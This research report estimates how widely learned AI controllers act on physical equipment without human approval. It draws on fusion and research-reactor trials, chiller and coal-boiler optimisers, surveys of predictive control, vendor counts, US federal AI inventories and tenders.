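Speed rules out human approval here. Conventional controllers can detect a tearing mode only after it has started, but the learned model predicted one about 200 milliseconds ahead, according to gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*. Rothstein and colleagues put the time for a change of mirror angle to affect the plasma at about 100 milliseconds, which leaves:

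200 ms of warning − 100 ms for the mirror to take effect = 100 ms to decide

PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds, so it could run about five cycles in that interval. Rothstein told gHale that a really focused operator responds "on the order of seconds", so the instability would begin before anyone could press an approval button. People instead choose the targets and limits in advance and study the results between plasmas. Even PACMAN is too slow for some events, such as a sudden vertical movement of the plasma, which can develop in under a millisecond.

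The fixed limits prevent extreme commands but do not guarantee a safe response. If two controllers issue conflicting commands, PACMAN sends neither, and if a controller is missing a measurement it needs, it computes nothing. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest adding a planned shutdown sequence for such cases.

Their paper focuses on the design and leaves the detailed results to companion papers. It is good evidence that learned models can control this hardware fast enough, but much weaker evidence that they are more reliable than conventional controllers. In one experiment, PACMAN steered all six of the machine's microwave sources at once towards goals the researchers had set, a problem for which they previously had no algorithm.

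Installation times may help in judging how fast learned control could spread. Rothstein told gHale that building PACMAN, which connects models to DIII-D's actuators, and installing the first model took months, while the second model took a couple of days. Once a site has built such a connection, it may be able to add further models quickly. But DIII-D is an experimental machine, and a commercial plant would probably repeat its safety checks for every model it added.

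Later versions do not always give the learned part more to do. In an earlier trial on the same machine, in 2024, the Princeton group used reinforcement learning to avoid tearing modes. One of its members imagined a single reward function that "turns many different knobs" to control several instabilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Researchers use AI to stabilise nuclear fusion reactions*. The group has also run a reinforcement-learning tearing controller within PACMAN. But the tearing controller that Rothstein and colleagues describe in detail combines a learned prediction with the simple thresholds above, partly because this lets physicists apply their own understanding of how to respond.

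### One rod in a research reactor

PUR-1, a reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, produces about enough power for ten microwave ovens, according to Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). It is the only reactor with fully digital controls that the NRC has licensed, which makes it convenient for software experiments. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, published in July 2026, reports that a team from the laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois adjusted the reactor's power automatically from Idaho. In September, Patel's *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (2026) called what appears to be the same test a first for the United States.

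The software moved a single auxiliary rod. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the rod as indium foils in a sealed plastic container, which an actuator moves within the reactor pool. Moving it displaces water and slightly changes the rate of the nuclear reaction, and so the reactor's power. The reactor's own control system still operated the three ordinary control rods. It sent data to the experiment through a one-way link, so the software could not send commands to those rods or to the safety system.

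The team first tested an automatic feedback loop that smoothed out small fluctuations in power. Such a loop need not involve any learning. The team then added a reinforcement-learning model, which Idaho National Laboratory credits with making the loop "further autonomous".

A learned model probably issued the rod commands in the second stage, but the published accounts do not confirm this. According to the laboratory, the model ran inside software that simulates the reactor. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes a model that itself simulates the reactor, so it might have supplied only predictions to the feedback loop. Automatic rod movement alone does not show learned control, because Theos and colleagues list PID, model predictive control and reinforcement learning as three ways to control the rod.

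The laboratory does not say how long either stage lasted, how large the fluctuations were or how an operator would have performed. The test showed that the team could close a control loop from Idaho to Indiana through a Microsoft data centre in Virginia. Theos and colleagues want such a loop to finish within one second. In separate tests at PUR-1, encrypting, sending and decrypting up to 2,000 signals took about 390 milliseconds on average, which would leave roughly 610 milliseconds to compute and return a command.

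The Purdue team needs learned approximations to meet that deadline, because its detailed simulations take about 2 hours for neutrons and 8.6 hours for heat and water flow. People already run PUR-1 by hand, and the motive for removing the operator is staffing. Stylianos Chatzidakis, the reactor's associate director, imagines one control room monitoring several small reactors hundreds or thousands of miles away. Trials like this one could make that technically plausible, but they would not settle whether a regulator would license it.

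Two weeks after the laboratory's announcement, Larson (2026) reported in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* that Microsoft and the US Department of Energy are using AI to automate reactor control and reduce licensing paperwork at national laboratories. This work may overlap heavily with the PUR-1 test, which ran partly on Microsoft's cloud and which Idaho National Laboratory presents as a contribution to the Genesis Mission. Unless the partners name another reactor, it is safer to count the two as one trial. The $60 million also covers work on documents, so treating it all as spending on reactor control would be a large overestimate.

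### Two chiller plants

The building trials have much better measurements. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both sites have chillers, large refrigeration machines that supply cold water for air conditioning. Every five minutes, the learned controller chose a combination of 12 settings, including water temperatures. The building-management system ran its own safety checks and then applied the settings automatically, so the controller was in closed-loop mode, although Luo and colleagues call its choices "recommendations". According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the controller returned control to the building's ordinary rules when it could find no safe action.

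Comparing the energy bill before and after would have been misleading, because cooling demand depends on the weather and on how many people are in the building. The team instead let the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller run the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. It discarded the first two hours after every handover, so that one controller's choices would not affect the other's score. It then sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within matching groups, and averaged the results:

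overall saving = sum of (share of time in each group × saving in that group)

The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy than the rule-based controller at the campus and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use complex. Engineers had tuned the rule-based controller before the trial, so it was a fairly demanding baseline, and a stronger one than the historical baseline Google used for its data centres.

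The average saving still depends on when a trial runs, because the controller saved more in cool weather and at low loads. Equipment running close to full capacity may leave it fewer choices. At one site the trial ran from mid-July to the start of November, with a pause in August. The cumulative saving rose during that time, but Luo and colleagues could not separate the effects of more training data, software fixes and autumn weather.

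The savings also exclude the work of making the controller acceptable. Facility managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was wrong, but they had never had to list every such situation in advance. The final list had 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on their results. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, and engineers had to work out which limits the plant needed.

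### What short trials can miss

In three months of alternate days, a controller runs for about 45 days, or 1,080 hours. Suppose it has a fault that strikes at random once in every ten years of operation, which is 87,600 hours. The chance of seeing that fault during the trial is only about 1.2 per cent. More generally, if a system has run for n hours without failing, then with 95 per cent confidence:

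failure rate < about 3 ÷ n per hour

By this rule, the 840-hour run at Yokkaichi ruled out only failure rates above about one in 280 hours. To show that failures happen less than once a decade, a controller would have to run for 30 years without one. Thirty plants could accumulate the same hours in one year, but they might all share a flaw that appears only in conditions that didn't occur at any of them that year.

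Equipment also changes slowly. Chillers lose efficiency over months or years as scale and dirt build up, then recover at once when someone cleans them. Temperature sensors drift, and Luo and colleagues recorded a large jump in the readings when staff recalibrated some of them. Their controller learned to allow for some sensor error, but few such events occur in three months. The team also did not let the controller change the order in which the chillers take turns, because the effects last for weeks.

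Close supervision also improves results. The developers fixed their software and revised the limits during the cooling trial, so some of the savings came from their work. An ordinary building manager would have less help. The trial design set the controller to run about half the time, so the results don't show how often operators would have chosen to switch it on.

The later history of the cooling trials suggests that good results do not guarantee wide use. In March 2026, more than four years after the trial that ended in November 2021, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still described the evidence as "two live field experiments rather than a broad durable rollout". The sites may have kept using the controller without publicising it. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) mentions another building, a 15,000-square-metre commercial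 property in Northern Europe, where learned agents took control of heating and ventilation in 2020.

At Yokkaichi, the 35-day run led to formal adoption in little more than a year. One possible reason for the difference is the work each controller replaced. The Yokkaichi controller spared operators constant manual adjustments. In the commercial buildings, rule-based software already ran the chillers, so a learned controller would have had to pay for itself almost entirely through lower energy bills.

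## Counts of installed systems since the 1990s

Suppliers and researchers have counted installations of learned controllers since the 1990s, when neural networks began adjusting coal-fired boilers without waiting for an operator's approval. It is hard to tell from these counts how fast such closed-loop control has spread, because most of them include systems that were later switched off.

### Neural networks on coal-fired boilers

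Burning coal produces nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and acid rain. Giving the flame less air reduces NOx but leaves more coal unburned. The best compromise depends on the settings of many dampers, fans and coal mills, and changes with the station's output and coal quality. In 1990 the US Congress required power stations to cut NOx but left them some choice of method. Some utilities used software to find better settings and so avoid installing new burners, according to *Power Plant Optimization Industry Experience* (2005), a report from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute.

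One of the first such systems was GNOCIS, the Generic NOx Control Intelligent System. The institute developed it with the British generator PowerGen, the American utility Southern Company and both countries' governments. *GNOCIS an update of the generic NOx control intelligent system* describes its two main parts. A neural network learns from operating data how the boiler forms NOx, and an optimiser searches the network's predictions for the best setpoints. A station might, for example, ask it to:

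choose the setpoints that minimise predicted unburned carbon, subject to predicted NOx ≤ the limit and to the permitted range of each setpoint

Engineers wrote the goal and the limits, and the learned model made the predictions. The station could run the software in advisory mode or in closed-loop mode, where it applied the setpoints "without operator intervention" (*Progress report on the development and demonstration of the Generic NOx Control*).

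The developers tried GNOCIS on two boilers. At one, the 500-megawatt Kingsnorth Unit 1 near London, the software worked with seven settings: burner tilt, excess air and five coal mills. To check the model, engineers held back data from four periods of operation and compared its advice with what the station's efficiency engineer and a combustion specialist would have told the operators.

Gaston Unit 4, in Alabama, was about half the size (accounts give 250 or 270 megawatts). The team there set out to build an advisory system, with no immediate plans for closed-loop control, so they put more work into the operators' displays than into automatic checks on the recommendations. During the project, they decided that closed-loop control would perform better and be easier to use, and they upgraded the system to apply the setpoints itself. In early closed-loop results near full load, unburned carbon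 fell by about 2.5 per cent and boiler efficiency rose by nearly 0.4 per cent. Google's cooling system also moved from advice to control about twenty years later.

The American company Pegasus Technologies made a commercial rival, NeuSIGHT. At the Labadie station in Missouri, it adjusted 24 settings and sent them straight to the control system, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. Operators could bypass it entirely or take back one group of settings and leave the rest under its control. The owner of the W. A. Parish station originally asked for an advisory system for Unit 8, because the unit lacked the modern digital control system that engineers generally believed closed-loop control needed. Pegasus found a cheap way to connect the neural network through a programmable logic controller, and the system passed a two-week acceptance test in June 1999.

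Modern Power Systems reported that NeuSIGHT was installed at more than 25 sites, "most operating in closed loop supervisory control". The magazine does not explain the count, which probably came from Pegasus. "Most" of 25 could mean anywhere from 13 to 24 sites, and a station with four boilers may have been counted as one site or as four.

### How many boilers kept the software

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) reported that more than 400 American generating units had used optimisation software by 2005, including about 280 to 300 coal-fired units. Only 100 to 130 of the systems on coal-fired units (35 to 45 per cent) were still running, all in closed-loop mode.

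The investigators contacted 15 utilities that had installed optimisers at several plants, covering about 100 units, and used what they learned to estimate the number across the industry. A utility that buys software for several plants may be more committed to it than one that tries it once, so the true number could be lower. They also gave rough figures for each supplier.

| Product or supplier | Installations reported by 2005 | Still in use |
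|---|---|---|
| Ultramax | About 65 | None |
| GNOCIS | About 20 | 1 |
| Pavilion | Not given | About half, from a sample of users |
| NeuCo | More than 100 | 50 to 70 per cent |
| Pegasus | About 70 in the US | 50 to 70 per cent |
| Emerson | 108 worldwide, 75 of them coal-fired | Not given; 24 coal-fired systems fitted the study's definition |
| Invensys | 15, of which 10 coal-fired | Not given |

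The suppliers' totals add up to about 289 installations if Emerson's is taken as 24 and Invensys's as its 10 coal-fired systems. This is within the 280 to 300 range, so the investigators may have just added the suppliers' totals. If so, they counted some boilers twice. The Cheswick station in Pennsylvania, for instance, was a demonstration site for GNOCIS in the 1990s and was on NeuCo's list by 2005. Applying the table's survival rates to the same totals gives 120 to 154 running systems, somewhat above the published 100 to 130, so all these figures are approximate.

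Some of the systems still running did not use neural networks, because the study covered any online software that balanced several settings and goals. EPRI attributes two-thirds of the running systems to NeuCo, Pegasus and URS (the supplier of GNOCIS), which all relied on neural networks. That would be about 67 to 87 boilers. The figure could be higher, since Emerson and Invensys also used neural networks in some products.

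Every system still in use ran in closed loop, partly because plants had abandoned Ultramax, which only gave advice. It had no effect once engineers stopped consulting it, and no plant kept it after the company disappeared. But running in closed loop did not guarantee that a system stayed in use. Excluding the 65 Ultramax systems, between 43 and 60 per cent were still running.

EPRI found several reasons why plants had stopped using software that worked:

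- **The motive disappeared.** Later rules required many stations to install equipment that removes NOx from the exhaust gas, so fine adjustment of the flame mattered less.
- **The boiler changed.** New burners, a new air heater or different coal meant recalibrating the model, usually with paid help from the supplier.
- **The system lost its champion.** At the Kingston station in Tennessee, GNOCIS fell out of use on Unit 9 when the engineer who looked after it moved to another plant.
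- **Staff distrusted it.** Some feared for their jobs, disliked its frequent changes or believed that a good operator could do as well.
- **The plant was too old.** Some units lacked the sensors or remote controls that the software needed.

Only the last of these is mainly about what the software could do. The investigators dismissed many of the staff's objections as misperceptions, and said that most thoroughly evaluated projects paid for themselves within three or four years. Suppliers helped them, so their optimism deserves some caution. Their figures on abandonment are more credible, because the institute had helped fund GNOCIS and gained nothing by reporting that only one of about twenty installations was still in use.

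There seems to be no later survey of the same kind. GE (2016) announced that it had bought NeuCo, and World Coal's *Coal's digital revolution* reported that a municipal utility in Owensboro, Kentucky, had been running NeuCo's boiler software for about ten years. Between 2019 and 2023, a project at a coal-fired station developed a closed-loop optimiser that used newer kinds of neural network. Its final report, *Deployment of Dynamic Neural Network Optimization to Minimize Heat Rate During Ramping*, lists similar systems at five other American units and six more that are scheduled. These figures cover only one group's method, so they do not show whether the total has risen or fallen since 2005. The total also falls when a coal-fired station with such a system closes, even if no one has decided against learned control.

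### Predictive control, the longest series

The longest series of counts covers model predictive control. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) reports 4,542 completed applications with linear models and 93 with nonlinear ones, based on figures collected from the main suppliers starting in mid-1999. *Industrial Model Predictive Control* (Badgwell and Qin, 2002), a set of slides on the same survey, rounds the total to 4,600 and compares it with 2,200 in late 1995.

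These two totals give a doubling time:

doubling time = years between the counts × ln 2 ÷ ln (later count ÷ earlier count)

From late 1995 to mid-1999 is about 3.6 years, so:

3.6 × ln 2 ÷ ln (4,600 ÷ 2,200) = 3.6 × 0.693 ÷ 0.738 = 3.4 years

Qin and Badgwell describe the gap between their surveys as four years in one passage and five in another, so the doubling time would be 3.8 or 4.7 years.

The totals have larger problems than the dates. The French company Adersa accounted for 1,438 applications, nearly a third of the later total, but its figure was for 1 January 1996, so some of the apparent growth after 1995 may come from better counting. Suppliers also decided for themselves what to call an application, so a single application might be a controller for an entire chemical plant or an engine controller sold in thousands of copies. The survey left out most of the controllers that operating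 companies had built or installed themselves. Qin and Badgwell urge caution in drawing conclusions from the numbers but consider it safe to say that use was growing rapidly.

Neural networks were used in 49 of the 4,635 applications, or about 1 per cent. All 49 were among the 93 nonlinear applications, which made up 2 per cent of the total. Of the 49, 43 used a product from Pavilion and 6 used one from Aspen Technology.

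In *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*, Piche, Keeler and colleagues claim slightly more, over 50 installed systems for the Pavilion product alone. They worked for Pavilion and may have counted at a later date or used a looser definition. Their main example is a Chevron reactor in Texas that made many grades of polyethylene, a common plastic. The reactor's response to some adjustments could vary tenfold between operating conditions, which made a linear model unreliable. They trained a neural network on two years of plant records to predict where the reactor would settle, and used a simpler model to predict how it would get there. The controller had been online for two years and had halved the average time to change grades.

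The two products also limited what the neural network could do. Pavilion's software let engineers set bounds on how strongly the model predicted the plant would respond to each adjustment. Aspen's software calculated a confidence index and gradually switched off the neural network when conditions moved outside its training data, leaving a linear model in control.

The 1 per cent figure depends on counting only neural networks as learned, but most of the linear models also came from data. In a typical project, engineers moved each of the plant's inputs up and down 8 to 15 times, over as many as 15 days, and fitted a model to the results. If such controllers count as learned, the process industries had several thousand learned controllers in 1999 rather than about 50. The doubling time applies only to this larger group. The survey gives no earlier figure for neural networks, so their growth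 can't be calculated from it.

Nobody seems to have continued the series. Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* later put the number of predictive controllers worldwide at more than 5,000. Slides from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) give a figure of "tens of thousands" of installations without explaining it, then present the 1999 survey. A trend line through these numbers would mostly reflect differences in how people counted.

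### Installed, switched on and abandoned

Some evidence suggests that predictive controllers run most of the time. *Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006) cites a Shell survey in which advanced controllers were on 86 per cent of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon that found 77 per cent.

The same article gives much worse figures for how long controllers last. It estimates that about 25 per cent fail within months of starting up, and another 40 per cent within about three years if they get inadequate support and no monitoring. A further 25 per cent keep working with reduced benefits, and only 10 per cent improve. The article does not explain the basis for these estimates, and it introduces a case study of software for maintaining such controllers, which was a reason to stress the problem.

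The averages and the failure rates can't describe the same controllers. If 65 per cent had stopped working and counted as zero, the average time in service could not exceed 35 per cent. The surveys of running time probably covered only controllers that companies still used and maintained. If both sets of figures were right for their own groups, 35 of every 100 installed controllers would still be in use and would run 77 per cent of the time, equivalent to about 27 controllers running continuously.

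Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020) reports that about 65 per cent of projects without regular model maintenance are turned off in their second and third years. This adds limited support for the failure rate, because one of its three sources is the 2006 article, and 65 is the sum of that article's 25 and 40 per cent. The other two sources are a private communication and a 2008 guide from ARC Advisory Group.

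Operators can also leave a controller on while giving it little to do. Oil & Gas Journal describes operators "pinching in" the limits until the controller has almost no room to act. Its logged time in service would still be high.

*Model Predictive Control in Industry*, a 2015 paper by Forbes, Patwardhan and other engineers from Honeywell, Saudi Aramco and a Canadian university, explains why a working controller may be off. A predictive controller sometimes lets one measurement drift from its target to bring a more important one closer. An operator used to separate control loops may see this as a mistake and turn the controller off for the rest of the shift. The Aramco engineers saw clearly better use of the controllers at plants where operators had basic training and talked regularly with the engineers. In a Japanese survey cited in the paper, 33 per cent of users called dealing with declining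 performance a major problem.

Nearly all this evidence concerns controllers with linear models, and neural networks might do better or worse. One hope was that neural networks could retrain themselves as a plant changed. GNOCIS Plus, the successor to the original GNOCIS, did this automatically, and Modern Power Systems called this its biggest advantage when the Mawan power station installed it. But of the twenty or so American plants that had GNOCIS Plus, only one was still using it in 2005. Retraining can correct a model that has drifted, but a plant can still stop using the system because an engineer has left or the reason for using it has disappeared.

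### Present-day counts

The clearest current count of installed systems comes from Imubit, an American company that sells neural-network controllers to refineries and other process plants. It had more than 90 closed-loop applications in September 2024, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Imubit launches closed loop AI optimization solution powered by reinforcement learning* (2024). A page on the company's website listed "100+" in December 2025, but another Imubit page still listed "over 90" in August 2026.

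The simplest explanation is that nobody updated one of the pages. The company may also have counted past projects on one page and current ones on the other, or new installations may have replaced systems that customers switched off. The first two figures suggest growth of about 11 per cent in 15 months, while the first and last suggest none in almost two years. "More than 90" could mean anything from 91 to 99, so neither conclusion can be ruled out.

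Some of these systems clearly have the authority to control equipment. The central European oil company MOL uses one on a catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. Imubit says the system continuously calculates setpoints and works with the refinery's existing advanced control, within limits that MOL's engineers set. The AI carries out its own decisions while the operator supervises.

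The label "closed loop" is less reliable elsewhere. *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* (Tan, 2026), written on Imubit's behalf, presents three cases from refining and chemicals. A count based on the title alone would include all three as closed-loop systems. In the case about deposits that build up inside a furnace's tubes, the software forecasts tube temperatures, diagnoses problems and "advises", according to PTQ (2026). It may also write setpoints, but the description fits an advisory system just as well.

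Independent counts are even harder to find. In 2026, ARC Advisory Group published a market study of AI that carries out decisions in continuous-process plants, a scope that would exclude software that only recommends decisions. Imubit announced that the study ranked it as a leader, but a ranking of suppliers does not show how many controllers are running. No public register seems to record where learned systems have closed-loop control of industrial plants.

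### Whether the counts support a trend

Pegasus's figures are the closest thing to a time series for neural networks alone. The company had more than 25 sites in about 2000 and about 70 American installations in 2005, which would mean a doubling time of roughly three and a half years. But sites and installations are different units. Ameren eventually installed the software on all four boilers at its Labadie station, which could count as one site or four installations. Pegasus also bought Ultramax and took over Pavilion's power-station technology during those years, and some Pavilion customers switched to Pegasus's software. Its total could therefore have grown without neural networks controlling any more boilers.

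Suppliers' lists also mix systems at very different stages. NeuCo's list of installations included the Boardman station in Oregon, where EPRI found that optimisation software had not come to play an important part. The study lists two NeuCo projects among the optimisers that the utility Dynegy had used, though neither was working yet, according to a footnote. A pilot on one boiler also counts as much towards a total as a system that has run for ten years.

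The largest distortion comes from systems that plants have retired. The number actually running follows a simple rule:

running next year = running this year × (1 − share switched off) + new installations

Suppose a supplier installs 20 systems every year and customers switch off a quarter of the running ones each year. After ten years the supplier could truthfully advertise 200 installations, up 11 per cent from 180 the year before. Only about 75 would still be running, up 2 per cent on the year before. The advertised total would keep rising by 20 a year, but the number in use would never pass 80.

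No available series is good enough to fit a trend for learned systems with closed-loop control. The predictive-control surveys come closest, because the same researchers put similar questions to the main suppliers twice. But two points are too few to show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down, and nearly all the models were linear. The boiler study is the only count based on asking owners what was still running, and it covers a single date.

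The older figures help in assessing claims that learned control is new. Neural networks probably controlled 67 to 87 American coal-fired boilers in 2005, after many others had been switched off. Two decades later, Imubit's total is similar, at about 90. A fleet of about a hundred controllers is therefore not by itself evidence of rapid growth. The comparison does not show a lack of growth either, because the two groups are in different industries and their systems may differ greatly in scope.

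The companies that run these plants probably have better numbers. Forbes and colleagues report that Saudi Aramco had more than 100 predictive controllers at 20 facilities in 2015, and that engineers at each site checked daily or weekly how much the controllers were used. Multiplying usage records like these by each unit's capacity would provide most of what is needed to calculate an authority share. The paper's one example of the company's benchmarking is a chart that labels the plants A, B and C and does not name the quantities it compares.

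## Tenders, public registers and surveys of operators

Suppliers decide for themselves what counts as an installation, and they rarely report systems that customers later switch off. Plant and network owners also leave records. Public bodies publish tenders before they buy software, US federal agencies list their uses of AI every year, and operating staff answer surveys. These records were not designed to show whether a system controls equipment directly or only advises, so a reader often has to infer this from a sentence or two.

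### The US federal inventory

Most US federal agencies must publish an annual list of their AI use cases. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the questions they answer. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) covers uses in development, on trial, in operation and recently retired, whether the agency built the software or bought it. Agencies report routine office uses, such as drafting documents or sorting email, on a separate consolidated list.

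OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memo behind the current rules, defines AI in a way that suits the study of learned systems fairly well. The definition includes all machine learning, however simple the model, and excludes software that follows only rules written by people. An ordinary PID loop therefore doesn't count as AI, but a predictive controller with a model fitted to plant data arguably should, though an engineer who has run one since the 1990s may not think of it as AI.

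The form is less helpful because none of its 32 possible fields records whether a person approves each action. The closest is a free-text box for the system's outputs, where an agency might write "recommended reservoir release" or "gate position". The field for stage of development is also ambiguous. OMB treats a use as operational if the agency is "actively" authorising or using it, so a controller that has permission to run but stays switched off all year could count as operational.

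### The 2024 and 2025 inventories

The two latest inventories show rapid growth in reported uses, but the rate depends on which version of the 2024 count one starts from.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported uses | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Uses flagged as higher risk | 351 (16.5%) | 445 (12.3%) |
| Main test for the flag | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI is a principal basis for the outcome |
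| NASA's uses | 18 | 425 |
| Energy Department's uses | 79 | 340 |

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase in reported federal AI uses at 105 per cent, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at nearly 70 per cent. The higher figure starts from the 1,757 uses in an archived early copy of OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), which covered 37 agencies. The lower figure is better because it starts from a more complete count of 2,133 uses, which 41 agencies had submitted by 23 January 2025.

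Much of that growth came from a change in reporting. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had not greatly changed its use of AI, but had begun to list research projects it previously left out. Without NASA, the total rises from 2,115 to 3,186, or 51 per cent. Nearly 60 per cent of uses with a known stage were still in development or on trial, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

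The inventory has one advantage over suppliers' lists, which is that agencies must report a retired use for one year before deleting it. FedScoop reports that roughly 9 per cent of the 2025 entries were retired, or about 325. Since a retired use should have appeared in the previous inventory:

share retired in a year ≈ 325 ÷ 2,133 ≈ 15 per cent

Some of these were probably projects that agencies dropped before anyone relied on them, so 15 per cent is not the failure rate of working systems. Unlike a cumulative total, though, it allows a rough correction for departures. Repeating the calculation over several years requires saved copies of each inventory and a way to match entries between them. Brookings found that some agencies do not give their uses permanent identifiers, which makes it hard to tell a new system from a renamed one.

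### Dams, power stations, waterways and air traffic

The Bureau of Reclamation, part of the Interior Department, runs dams and hydropower plants across the western United States. Five of its entries in an older edition of the Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* describe:

- mapping seasonal wetlands and floodplains from satellite images
- forecasting temperature and rainfall two to six weeks ahead
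- forecasting river flow ten days ahead
- estimating how much snow lies in the mountains
- forecasting seasonal water supply with software called PyForecast

All five produce information. A good inflow forecast could change how much water a dam releases, but no entry describes software that opens a gate.

The Department of the Interior's first AI inventory listed 38 uses, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Development* (2025), and the department reported 180 in 2024. None of those 180 was flagged for safety or rights, and the department reports no high-impact uses under the newer rules either.

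The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, reported 39 uses in 2024, again with none flagged. A separate list, the *Consolidated Artificial Intelligence Inventory*, covers 21 common commercial uses, which don't belong in a count of control systems. On its current inventory page, TVA says it has identified no high-impact uses.

The Army Corps of Engineers operates many large dams and the locks on much of the country's inland waterway network. The Corps belongs to the Defense Department, which is exempt from the inventory, so its own uses should be absent, although it appears as a partner in Reclamation's snow-forecasting competition. A reader who searched the inventory for locks and found nothing would therefore learn very little about them.

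The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages American air traffic, reports through the Transportation Department. That department listed 66 uses of AI in 2024, none of them flagged. POLITICO Pro's *AI at the FAA* describes tools that predict delays, congestion and possible conflicts between aircraft, and others that identify recurring safety risks. These tools produce forecasts and analysis for people to act on.

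| Owner | Records | Entries describing action | Entries describing information or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Reclamation | Five entries in an older inventory | 0 | 5 |
| Energy Department | One 2025 entry, on emergency reports | 0 | 1 |
| TVA | 39 uses in 2024, none flagged | Not established | Not established |
| FAA | Press accounts of its prediction tools | Not established | Not established |
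| Army Corps of Engineers | Exempt | Not established | Not established |

FedScoop reports that the Energy Department "began offloading some emergency operations to AI", which suggests more authority than the system in the department's entry has. The tool gathers information about incidents near nuclear-security and other sites, which speeds up reporting. It apparently replaces staff who would have collected the information, and it has no described connection to equipment.

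None of the six entries describes direct action, but six are too few to estimate a share for the whole government. Even a random sample of six would have a 26 per cent chance (0.8⁶) of containing no such case if a fifth of all entries described direct action.

### What the "high-impact" label captures

OMB calls a use of AI high-impact when the output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights, health or safety, critical infrastructure or certain other interests. Agencies must presume that some categories of use are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of infrastructure, traffic control systems and industrial equipment that could seriously injure someone. An official who decides that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing.

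The high-impact label can apply with or without human oversight, so it measures the consequences of a use rather than whether the system can control equipment directly. It may cover an AI system that recommends a medical treatment to a doctor but not one that adjusts an office building's fans on its own. Most of the 2025 high-impact uses were at the Department of Veterans Affairs, followed by the justice, homeland security and energy departments. A rise in the total could therefore come entirely from hospitals and police work.

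The absence of a high-impact label is more informative, at least for dangerous equipment. If a learned system moved a spillway gate without approval, its output would be a principal basis for the movement, because nothing else would decide it. The agency would have to report the system as high-impact unless it could show that a wrong movement would do no significant harm. Interior states that it has no such uses, which is moderate evidence that learned systems do not directly control safety-critical equipment at Reclamation's dams.

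The same inference is weaker for TVA. TVA describes high-impact uses as those that directly affect individual rights or public safety, and omits critical infrastructure, which OMB's definition includes. A system like GNOCIS, which TVA's Kingston power station once used, could continuously change a boiler's settings without an obvious threat to the public, so TVA might reasonably list it today without the high-impact label.

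Agencies also have some freedom to avoid the high-impact label. FedScoop counts 110 uses that fell into a category presumed to be high-impact but were judged by agencies not to be. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, calls the principal-basis test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, argues that it is hard to say whether software is a principal basis for a decision when a person also takes part. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the software plays any part in the decision.

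In Wirtschafter's analysis of the uses that Brookings could match between the two years, agencies kept the designation for 175 (85 per cent) of the 207 flagged in 2024. They removed it from the other 32, in more than half of those cases because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. They added it to eight uses. The change in wording therefore had a fairly small effect on the systems that appear in both inventories.

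The high-impact label also brings obligations, which gives agencies a reason to avoid it. Around the April 2026 deadline for adopting safeguards, several agencies edited their inventories, and some removed high-impact labels. More than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. The missing information includes whether a system has a fail-safe, one of the few details on the form that would help someone judge a physical control system.

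### Three places to look for tenders

A public body that wants to buy a control system often has to describe it in a tender. If the description includes a connection to equipment, it may be evidence, months or years before the system runs, that the body intends to let the system control that equipment.

Tenders Electronic Daily (TED) publishes notices for larger public contracts in the European Union. It is especially useful because EU procurement rules cover many water, energy and transport utilities as well as government departments. Some competitive activities are exempt, including electricity generation in several countries. Each notice has standard codes for the type of purchase. A code for a supervisory control system narrows the search, but it does not show whether the software learns. The detailed specification is often on the buyer's website and in the local language.

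SAM.gov, the US government's portal for federal contracts, contains early market research, requests for bids, awards, and justifications for limiting competition. It does not normally cover purchases by cities and states, which own most American waterworks and traffic signals, so a search of SAM.gov alone would miss much of the relevant equipment.

China's finance ministry publishes notices from government bodies on the China Government Procurement Network. Large state-owned companies, including power companies, usually buy through other tendering platforms. Searching only the government site for 闭环控制 (closed-loop control) or 无人值守 (unattended operation) would therefore miss many tenders for the Chinese grid.

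### Coding a notice

Classifying notices has to separate three questions: whether the software learns from data, whether it can write to the controls, and whether a person must approve each change. The categories below are an illustrative scheme based on these questions.

| Code | What the buyer wants | Wording that supports the code |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A forecast, diagnosis or alarm | "forecast", "anomaly detection" |
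| Advice | A proposed change that a person must approve | "decision support", "operator confirmation" |
| Closed loop | Changes without prior approval | "write setpoints", "without operator intervention" |
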